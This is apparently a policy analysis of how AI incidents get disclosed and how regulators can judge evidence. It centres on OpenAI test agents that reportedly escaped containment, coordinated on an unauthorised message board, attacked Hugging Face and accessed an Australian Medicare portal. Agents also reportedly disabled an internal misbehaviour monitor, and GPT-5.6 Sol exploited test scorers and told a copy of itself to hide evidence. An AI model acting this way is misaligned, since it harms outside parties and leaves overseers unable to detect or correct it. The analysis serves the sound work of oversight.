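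Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have given a full account of the intrusion alone. Hugging Face could examine its own machines, and it found that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. OpenAI held the records that tied the intrusion to a particular test, but says it didn't realise what had happened until Hugging Face contacted it.

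The California Attorney General's November complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI had something to report before Hugging Face was attacked only if it noticed these signs and ignored them. Hugging Face's evidence can't show whether that happened, because it records what the agents did and not what OpenAI's staff noticed.

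The first evidence on that point came from a July 24 Reuters report, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack for a week. Eleven days later, state attorneys general cited the Reuters story in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) and demanded everything OpenAI had on how it discovered the intrusion. They also asked about other cases in which models had used exposed passwords or keys on public services, in wording that appears to come from OpenAI's own statements. Officials were thus using a press leak and OpenAI's own admissions to decide what to request. City & State PA (2026) reports that the coalition had 15 states. According to the Iowa Attorney General, the coalition asserted that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe put those states at imminent risk of substantial harm.

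#### What OpenAI changed in its account

OpenAI's early account described a test involving two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that it called "even more capable". By late September, it said the unreleased model had been the main driver, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). That detail matters to officials deciding whether a model already on sale needs urgent attention.

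The company at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A regulator might consider the matter closed once the company has repaired a security flaw. But if the cause is how the models behave, the same thing could happen wherever they run, so the regulator should ask about other incidents.

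Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, which seems likely. But even a careful reader who saw only OpenAI's statement could conclude that no company's customers were affected.

#### What the August reports added

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack on August 26. In its report, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission is fairly credible because it damages the company.

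METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed were isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could see the attack arriving, but presumably not the board where the agents discussed it.

METR and Hugging Face also disagreed about the motive. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the intruder wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. METR had better evidence because it studied the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, whereas Hugging Face had to infer a motive from what they accessed. METR's reading gives officials more reason to doubt test results generally, because an agent that learns how a scorer works may be able to get undeserved credit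 on other tests too, while stealing one set of answers spoils only one test.

METR's work depended on OpenAI, which held the logs and decided who could read them. METR says it took no money for the investigation. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company "commissioned and published" a separate independent report. If he was referring to METR's report, "commissioned" can't have meant that OpenAI paid METR for it. METR's statement doesn't cover who paid for Redwood's time.

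A voluntary arrangement probably can't achieve more than this investigation did. OpenAI had already admitted to the attack, was under pressure from several states, and had a strong interest in a credible report. A developer whose incident is still secret has none of these reasons to let an evaluator read its logs.

Nonprofit evaluators also told lawmakers what they had learned about the industry. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR was among those who told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or just instruct the models to behave. Hugging Face couldn't have supplied this information, because a victim sees only the attack against it.

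### The Medicare delay

In June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. The date comes from the California complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The system they accessed was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't report the access to the Australian government until September. By September 23, the BBC and The New York Times were covering it.

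The government waited at least nine weeks for notice, counting from June 30 to September 1, the dates most favourable to OpenAI. If the access was on June 1 and the notice came on September 23, it waited more than 16 weeks.

That delay includes the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell anyone. If the company found the access only when it searched old records after the Hugging Face incident, it took at least several weeks to notice and may have disclosed it soon afterward. If it knew in June, it went the whole period without disclosing it. Only OpenAI's internal records could show how long each part lasted, which matters wherever a reporting deadline runs from discovery, as California's does.

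Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government doesn't appear to have raised the alarm. It may not have noticed the access, or may not have known that an AI agent was responsible. Victims have evidence of an incident, but may lack the skill or time to recognise it. A large government website receives a lot of automated traffic, so one more odd visitor may not attract attention.

Some later cases raise the same difficulty. Four advocacy groups listed several of them in a lawsuit filed on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The police would have known they had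 received a tip, but a false tip from an AI model can look much like one from a person.

The opening paragraphs of that complaint cite a news story for each of these examples. Journalists had therefore reported enough for private groups to sue without seeing any developer's logs. The groups' claims remain allegations.

### Whether one disclosure prompted others

Anthropic disclosed its first cases nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Meta made a similar admission in August. Google confirmed a case after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

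The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. The Anthropic incidents had begun more than three months earlier but came out at the end of July. An obvious explanation is that Anthropic read about Hugging Face and checked whether its own tests had the same weakness. The timing doesn't prove this, because the companies were all building more capable agents and might have run into and noticed the same trouble at about the same time.

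A rival's disclosure could have this effect by showing other developers what to look for, alerting them that victims may already hold evidence against them, and making an admission less embarrassing. The first company to say that it lost control of its agents may look uniquely careless in a way that the third does not. OpenAI has since defended itself on these grounds, telling NPR that "every major AI lab" had identified the same challenge.

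The Google case looks different because a newspaper published first. Reporters can pressure a company that has not responded to its rivals' openness, but they depend on tips.

#### OpenAI's search of its own records

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to begin a broad review of what its models had done online. Hugging Face had reported one attack, but OpenAI found many more incidents.

- On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six new incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
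- By September 26, it had notified dozens of outside organisations. It also said that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that it was removing user images posted to hosting sites.
- By October 2, it had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026).
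- On October 16, it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two as "critical", although it had not discovered or disclosed them until months later, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports.

A machine that read one gigabyte every second would need about 19 months to read 50 petabytes. OpenAI can use many machines at once, but said the review would still take months. That is a reasonable explanation for some late disclosures. It also means OpenAI had been keeping records of its agents' activity without examining them well enough to notice "critical" incidents.

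Notifying victims may improve disclosure more than the public summaries do. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, and each can check OpenAI's account against its own logs and go to the press or a regulator if the two differ. OpenAI began with cases where a model might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, and cases where a third party had suffered harm, so organisations affected in smaller ways may receive notices later.

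The public summaries don't name the organisations. This protects victims from embarrassment and copycat attacks but makes the summaries hard to check. If a university finds traces of an AI agent on its servers, neither it nor a journalist can easily tell whether OpenAI has already counted that incident. Outsiders therefore can't be sure which cases are on both lists, and they would need to know that to estimate how many are missing from both.

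### What investigators obtained

The states began with a letter and then issued subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August for all potentially relevant documents and data. California opened a formal investigation in September and, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), served a subpoena at the end of that month.

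Both states relied on general consumer-protection law. Alabama wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. California sued on November 16 under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. California had already taken the position that the attack fell outside the incident-reporting rules in its AI law, so its older laws were more useful for investigating the attack.

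California may also have had an earlier source of information. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO story, quotes Bonta as saying in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". A year earlier, he was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring in return for binding commitments on security. It is unclear from his remark whether OpenAI contacted his office or his office read the news and contacted OpenAI.

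#### More than 80 incidents, and 27

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

If both figures count the same thing, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew of, leaving at least 54 undisclosed. NPR adds that, according to the state, the larger figure also exceeds the number outside researchers had found. On this evidence, victims, journalists and researchers together had missed many incidents.

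The figures may not count the same thing. The complaint refers to losses of control, while Bonta's office has also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent that reaches the internet without permission is out of control even if it attacks nobody. IBTimes UK similarly notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

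Incidents can also be counted in different ways. A company could record the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, as one loss of control or as several. One public summary could cover a group of similar cases. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, but this is a separate count because one incident can affect several organisations.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI was still searching its records, and it may have told investigators about cases it planned to publish after warning the victims. A regulator could check this by asking when each incident happened, when OpenAI found it, and when OpenAI told the victim, the state and the public. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

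An estimate based on public information could also fall far short of the larger figure. Suppose outsiders had found 12 of OpenAI's incidents and OpenAI had disclosed 10 of those 12. The capture–recapture formula would give a total of about 32 (27 × 12 / 10), well under half of what OpenAI allegedly admitted, because the two lists overlap heavily.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri told several news organisations, including CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models did. He pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. In the quoted statements, OpenAI does not dispute the figures of 80 and 27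 or explain the difference between them.

The reply is partly persuasive, because OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face incident than the victim could have and gave outsiders enough access to describe embarrassing details. But openness about one incident doesn't resolve the complaint about the others. The state mainly objects that it still can't see what OpenAI calls a loss of control, or what happened each time.

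Bonta said in September that his office was looking at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

#### What compulsion added

The main thing investigators learned that publicity had not revealed was the total. Even without details, a total shows how much is missing. Once OpenAI had given the state a figure above 80, the state knew there was more to disclose, so OpenAI lost the protection that silent managers have in Dye's model.

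It is less certain that the subpoena produced the figure. The complaint calls the figure an admission, while OpenAI says it has been engaging constructively with the office. The company might have given the number voluntarily to show good faith. Either way, OpenAI told an official who could compel an answer before it told the public, and the public learned the number only because the official sued.

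Compulsion also had limits. A subpoena gives an official a right to records, but a company willing to resist can make the official go to court for them. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena. Bonta sued 47 days after serving it. The state alleges that the company had sent little more than published material and redacted messages.

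The fines sought in California's lawsuit are unlikely to worry OpenAI. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. The state's other requests are more serious, because it wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models and to take any profits from the alleged misconduct.

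#### When disclosures become evidence

NPR reports that California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures to make its case. The complaint's account of about 1,200 agents on a message board, of whom about 700 joined the attack, also matches what METR found after OpenAI gave it access to its logs. Other developers might decide to publish less and keep investigators out. The theory of voluntary disclosure usually assumes that silence makes people suspicious, but a developer might accept some suspicion to avoid giving the state evidence for a complaint.

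This effect may be modest. The victim had already revealed the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could not have avoided scrutiny by staying silent. The complaint also accuses the company of withholding information and making misleading statements about its safeguards, not only of having incidents. For example, it alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. A developer that disclosed its incidents fully and described its safeguards accurately would have a better defence against those claims.

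The risk is greater for an incident that nobody else knows about. Publishing it could bring a lawsuit, and hiding it might bring nothing.

### Incidents without an outside witness

Some of the incidents happened entirely inside OpenAI. The complaint alleges that a swarm of experimental agents compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system meant to flag misbehaving models and had turned off its alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed no affected outside parties and said it didn't yet have "a satisfying explanation".

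That disclosure is evidence that OpenAI will admit to problems others have not already found, since no victim could have reported the weakened alerts. Still, OpenAI published it three weeks after California served its subpoena, when the company might have expected investigators to find the incident in its records. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have published the same thing a year earlier.

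Incidents in which an agent disables its own monitoring may also be among the most informative for a regulator. An attack on an outside website shows that a developer's containment failed once, but an agent that disables its monitoring may be hiding further failures from the developer. Neither a subpoena nor an honest search of the developer's records would necessarily find those failures.

When an incident affects no one outside the company, employees are the people most likely to be able to contradict the company's account. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up about safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

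## When regulators cannot judge the technical evidence

Subpoenas and outside reports give officials more evidence, but officials still have to work out what it means. They may not understand what a test's score measures or how the evaluator calculated it. Even if they understand every test in a report, they may not know which tests the developer left out. They also may not know the evaluator's interests, such as who pays it and who had to approve its report.

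An official may not know how to interpret a confusing score, that a test is missing, or that the evaluator hopes for another contract. These problems need different remedies. Technical training would help the official interpret the score, but it wouldn't reveal the missing test. A complete list of tests wouldn't show the evaluator's interest in another contract.

### One model, three estimates

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows all three problems. METR (2026) gave the model software tasks to estimate its "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model can keep running. METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day,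 according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol's result depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

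| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

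The right figure depends on what the official wants to know. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, while an official worried about hacking might pay more attention to the cheating, since finding and exploiting a bug is a hacking skill. The 270-hour figure probably overstates Sol's ability at ordinary software work, because a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it could do the task without one. The 11.3-hour figure may understate that ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated.

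The scoring rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Comparing Sol's 270 hours with the other models' usual scores would produce a very different ranking, but the comparison would be unfair because METR normally counts cheating as failure.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An official who accepts them is therefore relying partly on the developer's own scores, without knowing whether OpenAI had others that contradicted them.

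METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change any of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

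A non-expert could use this result sensibly without being able to run the tests, because METR's post explains the scoring rules, the weak data and OpenAI's right of approval. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours" in a summary would not know about these limitations.

### Whether people are suspicious of silence

The theory of disclosure relies on regulators assuming the worst about whatever a developer leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people reason this way. In the experiment, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed.

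Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted receivers' actions accurately, and those who expected less suspicion withheld more.

Suppose every developer with a risk above 6 on the 0-to-10 scale from earlier sections stayed silent. An official who did not treat silence as a sign of higher risk would underestimate these developers' average risk by three points.

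To correct this mistake, regulators would have to learn many times over what silent companies had been hiding. California may have learned this once, from incidents that OpenAI allegedly hadn't published, but most omissions never come to light. Officials may do better than the players in an experiment because they have colleagues and lawyers who can remind them to ask what is missing, but it would still be unwise to rely on their suspicion alone.

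### Hearing one expert or two

Milgrom and Roberts argued that opposed parties can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the truth, but in their model the decision-maker can understand the evidence. AI researchers have tested a harder case, asking whether having two AI systems argue with each other could let people supervise systems that know more than they do. In a typical experiment, a judge chooses between two answers after hearing either two AI debaters that defend opposite answers or a single AI adviser that defends one. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time.

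In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Debaters could read the stories, and a tool confirmed whether their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time with no help, 78 percent with one adviser and 88 percent with two debaters. When AI models acted as judges, the figures were 48, 54 and 76 percent.

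More persuasive AI debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. This suggests that a developer's skill at presenting evidence is more dangerous when nobody equally skilled replies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason to worry about lone advisers. People who had little confidence in their own answer found AI systems' arguments for false claims as persuasive as those for true ones. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive than arguments for true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth, and officials who need outside experts usually won't have that confidence.

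Two later studies used questions on which people already had beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. The table shows how often human judges were right before and after they got help.

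| Experiment | One adviser | Two opposed debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% unaided, 78% with help | 60% unaided, 88% with help |
| Rahman and colleagues | From 61.4% to 60.0% | From 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | From 51.3% to 48.8% | From 41.3% to 57.6% |

All three results favour debate, but the later two are much weaker. Rahman and colleagues found that debate had a large advantage over a single adviser among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, and a smaller one among sceptics that could have been chance. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started out less accurate than a coin toss, so even answering at random would have improved their accuracy. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, the group's final accuracy of 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than guessing.

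These experiments also overstate the benefit of debate by comparing it with an adviser who is wrong half of the time. Developers are probably right more often than that. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested an adviser that could choose which answer to defend. AI judges believed this adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges somewhat less likely to accept correct answers but much more likely to reject wrong ones. A regulator would often want that trade-off, since wrongly accepting a safety claim can do more harm than wrongly doubting one.

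#### When a second expert does not help

Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine kinds of task. When the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, judges usually did better with a debate than answering alone. When nothing was hidden, as in mathematics and logic, debate helped little or not at all. Judges did best when they could read the text themselves. For a regulator, an opposing evaluator may therefore be most useful for bringing out evidence the developer holds. Once officials have that evidence and can understand it, they may do better to read it directly than to rely on two experts' accounts of it.

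*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at cases where the judge can see everything. One AI model solved a programming problem or puzzle, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing.

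Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a regulator should ask whether an outside critic can judge the evidence better than the regulator's own staff, and should give the staff time to verify a few of the critic's claims. One good written critique might be as useful as a long hearing.

The least capable judges may do better when experts work through a disagreement together instead of debating it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested this with AI experts who went through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3 percent worse. The comparison used one pair of expert models, so the evidence is tentative. A regulator could try this by asking a developer and its critic for a joint statement of what they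 agree on and the exact step where they begin to disagree.

The AI models in these experiments range from GPT-4-Turbo in early 2024 to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Newer models might be better at arguing for the truth or at misleading, and Carro and colleagues give little reason to think AI judges will keep up. In their tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. An agency that used an AI model to read opposing reports could therefore end up with worse judgements than if it had asked the model directly.

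### Why a dispute about future risk is different

The researchers in these experiments already knew the right answer to every question, and one debater was defending it. In a dispute over whether a new model could cause a disaster next year, nobody knows the answer beforehand, both sides may be wrong, and the decisive evidence may not exist yet.

Waiting to see whether an incident occurs may not settle the dispute either. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious incident at 1 percent a year and a critic puts it at 10 percent. The developer's estimate implies a 99 percent chance of a year without an incident, and the critic's implies 90 percent, so one such year makes the developer's estimate only 1.1 times as credible relative to the critic's as it was before. It would take about 24 years without an incident for the evidence to favour the developer's estimate by ten to one, and the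 model would be out of use by then.

The experiment with the stories also depended on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that, without a way to verify quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right. Logs, test scripts and transcripts could serve the same purpose in a dispute over AI if the regulator can confirm that they are complete and unaltered.

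A regulator can get more help from opposed experts if it breaks their dispute into smaller questions. Experts can't prove whether a model will cause a disaster, but they can usually show whether it completed a particular attack in a test, how many attempts it needed and whether its safeguards were on. The regulator must still judge what those facts imply, which is hard, but the question is narrower and leaves less room for invention.

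### Government testers

Governments can also hire people who understand the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) both evaluate AI models. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A capable government laboratory can explain scores to officials and repeat tests they don't trust. It also doesn't need developers as paying clients.

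CAISSI was in a weak position to judge technical evidence in autumn 2026. HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a copy of an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. METR had raised commitments of about seven times CAISSI's annual funding in six months. CAISSI also had no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

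The US centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. State regulators can't use findings that CAISI neither publishes nor shares with them. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what a developer would have to show government testers, or what a good result would mean.

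A government tester has interests too. Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. HeadTopics reports that some critics fear the centre might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and a published report, unlike a private briefing, would let outsiders check for interference.

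Some joint work was still being published. Scale AI, which builds AI tests, released DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test contains 600 questions whose answers could serve either useful or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

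Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models can learn widely circulated ones. Scale benefits if governments agree, but the point is sound. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has launched a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Private questions make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but government testers would still need the developer's records to see which of its own tests it did not report.

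### Standard reports and assurance levels

A standard report format would help most with omissions and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose that all audit reports follow the same structure, covering scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and that auditors be required to disclose their financial relationships. For capability tests, a form could also require the exact model version, the number of attempts, the rule for scoring cheating and the result under the main alternative rule. An official with no technical training can notice a blank field on a form more easily than missing information in a report with no set format.

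The form would do harm if it asked for only one number. Under METR's usual rule, it would have listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours without showing readers how much that figure depended on the rule. The form also can't list tests that the developer kept to itself, although missing results would be easier to spot if developers had to register their tests before running them.

Officials also need to know how far to trust a report. Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels. At the higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says and examines the whole organisation rather than mainly one system.

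- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and a broader view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

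The levels could stop officials from treating every "independent assessment" as equally strong. But for the most serious risks, a regulator may want an assurance that no auditor can yet give. The level also describes only the audit, so even a very dangerous model could receive an AAL-4 audit. If auditors grade their own work, they will be tempted to claim a higher level than they reached. An official who can't judge the tests probably can't judge the grade either.

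### What disagreement and agreement show

When experts disagree, officials can learn a lot by asking why, even if they can't follow the technical argument. Sometimes the experts measured different things, as with the two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Sometimes they had different evidence, as when METR and Hugging Face drew different conclusions about why OpenAI's agents attacked. More access or a repeat of the test may settle such cases. Experts may also agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is for officials, not the experts, to decide.

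If experts still disagree after they have shared their evidence, the disagreement probably reflects real uncertainty. Basing safeguards on the midpoint of their estimates can then be a mistake. Suppose one evaluator puts a model's risk at 2 out of 10 and another at 8, and the official finds them equally credible. If weak safeguards on a dangerous model would be a much worse mistake than strong safeguards on a safe one, the official should set safeguards well above the level appropriate for a risk of 5.

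Agreement among evaluators is reassuring only if they could have made different mistakes. Suppose each evaluator's score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five independent scores has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the evaluators use similar tests and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the standard deviation of the average is 9.2, and adding more such evaluators could not bring it below 8.9. The five scores together are then about as precise as 1.2 independent ones. An official who didn't know that all five evaluators used the same test scripts or the same restricted version of the model would find their reports far more convincing than they should be.

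Carro and colleagues found a similar problem in panels of AI judges. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, which could be chance. When the seven judges came from several different models and had different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. In the identical panels, judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Professional evaluators may behave differently, but the result is a reason to collect evaluators' conclusions separately before they confer.

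A regulator choosing a second evaluator should look for one whose methods, access or funders differ from the first's. A small team that reads internal logs may add more information than several large teams that all send requests to the finished model.

### Models that recognise a test

All the evaluators can be wrong at once if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

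If each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous behaviour and their mistakes are independent, three evaluators will all miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But if half of that 20 percent comes from the model recognising tests and behaving well for every evaluator, all three will miss it about 10 percent of the time, and adding more evaluators can't bring that below 10 percent. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem either, because a model can recognise a test without having seen the questions before.

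Good results can therefore be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI could detect Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested they would also notice worse behaviour. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator comparing two system cards would naturally prefer the model with fewer recorded incidents, but that model could be either safer or better at hiding its misbehaviour.

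METR says that ordinary testing before release can't rule out the second explanation, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. They could then compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of everyday use, where it had less reason to think it was being tested. They could also check whether training had taught the model to hide its reasoning. The developer holds the records needed for both checks, so an official who can't judge the technical evidence also has to find out whether the evaluator saw them.

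## How laws choose, pay and license evaluators

Officials who can't judge a test themselves have to rely on the evaluator. In nearly every current law and proposal, the developer picks and pays the evaluator. Lawmakers have mostly tried to limit the conflict of interest with licences, bans on fees that depend on results, and rules about who sees the report. The first compulsory audits in the United States are due in 2028, so nobody yet knows how well these protections work.

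| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who licenses it | Who gets the full report | What follows from a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | Not specified | Nobody | EU AI Office | Possible fine for the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer, while officials get a redacted copy | No penalty aimed at the auditor |
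| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | A state agency | Developer | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer and a Commerce Department official | No penalty aimed at the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Developer | Developer | The same official | Developer and official, at the same time | Loss of licence |
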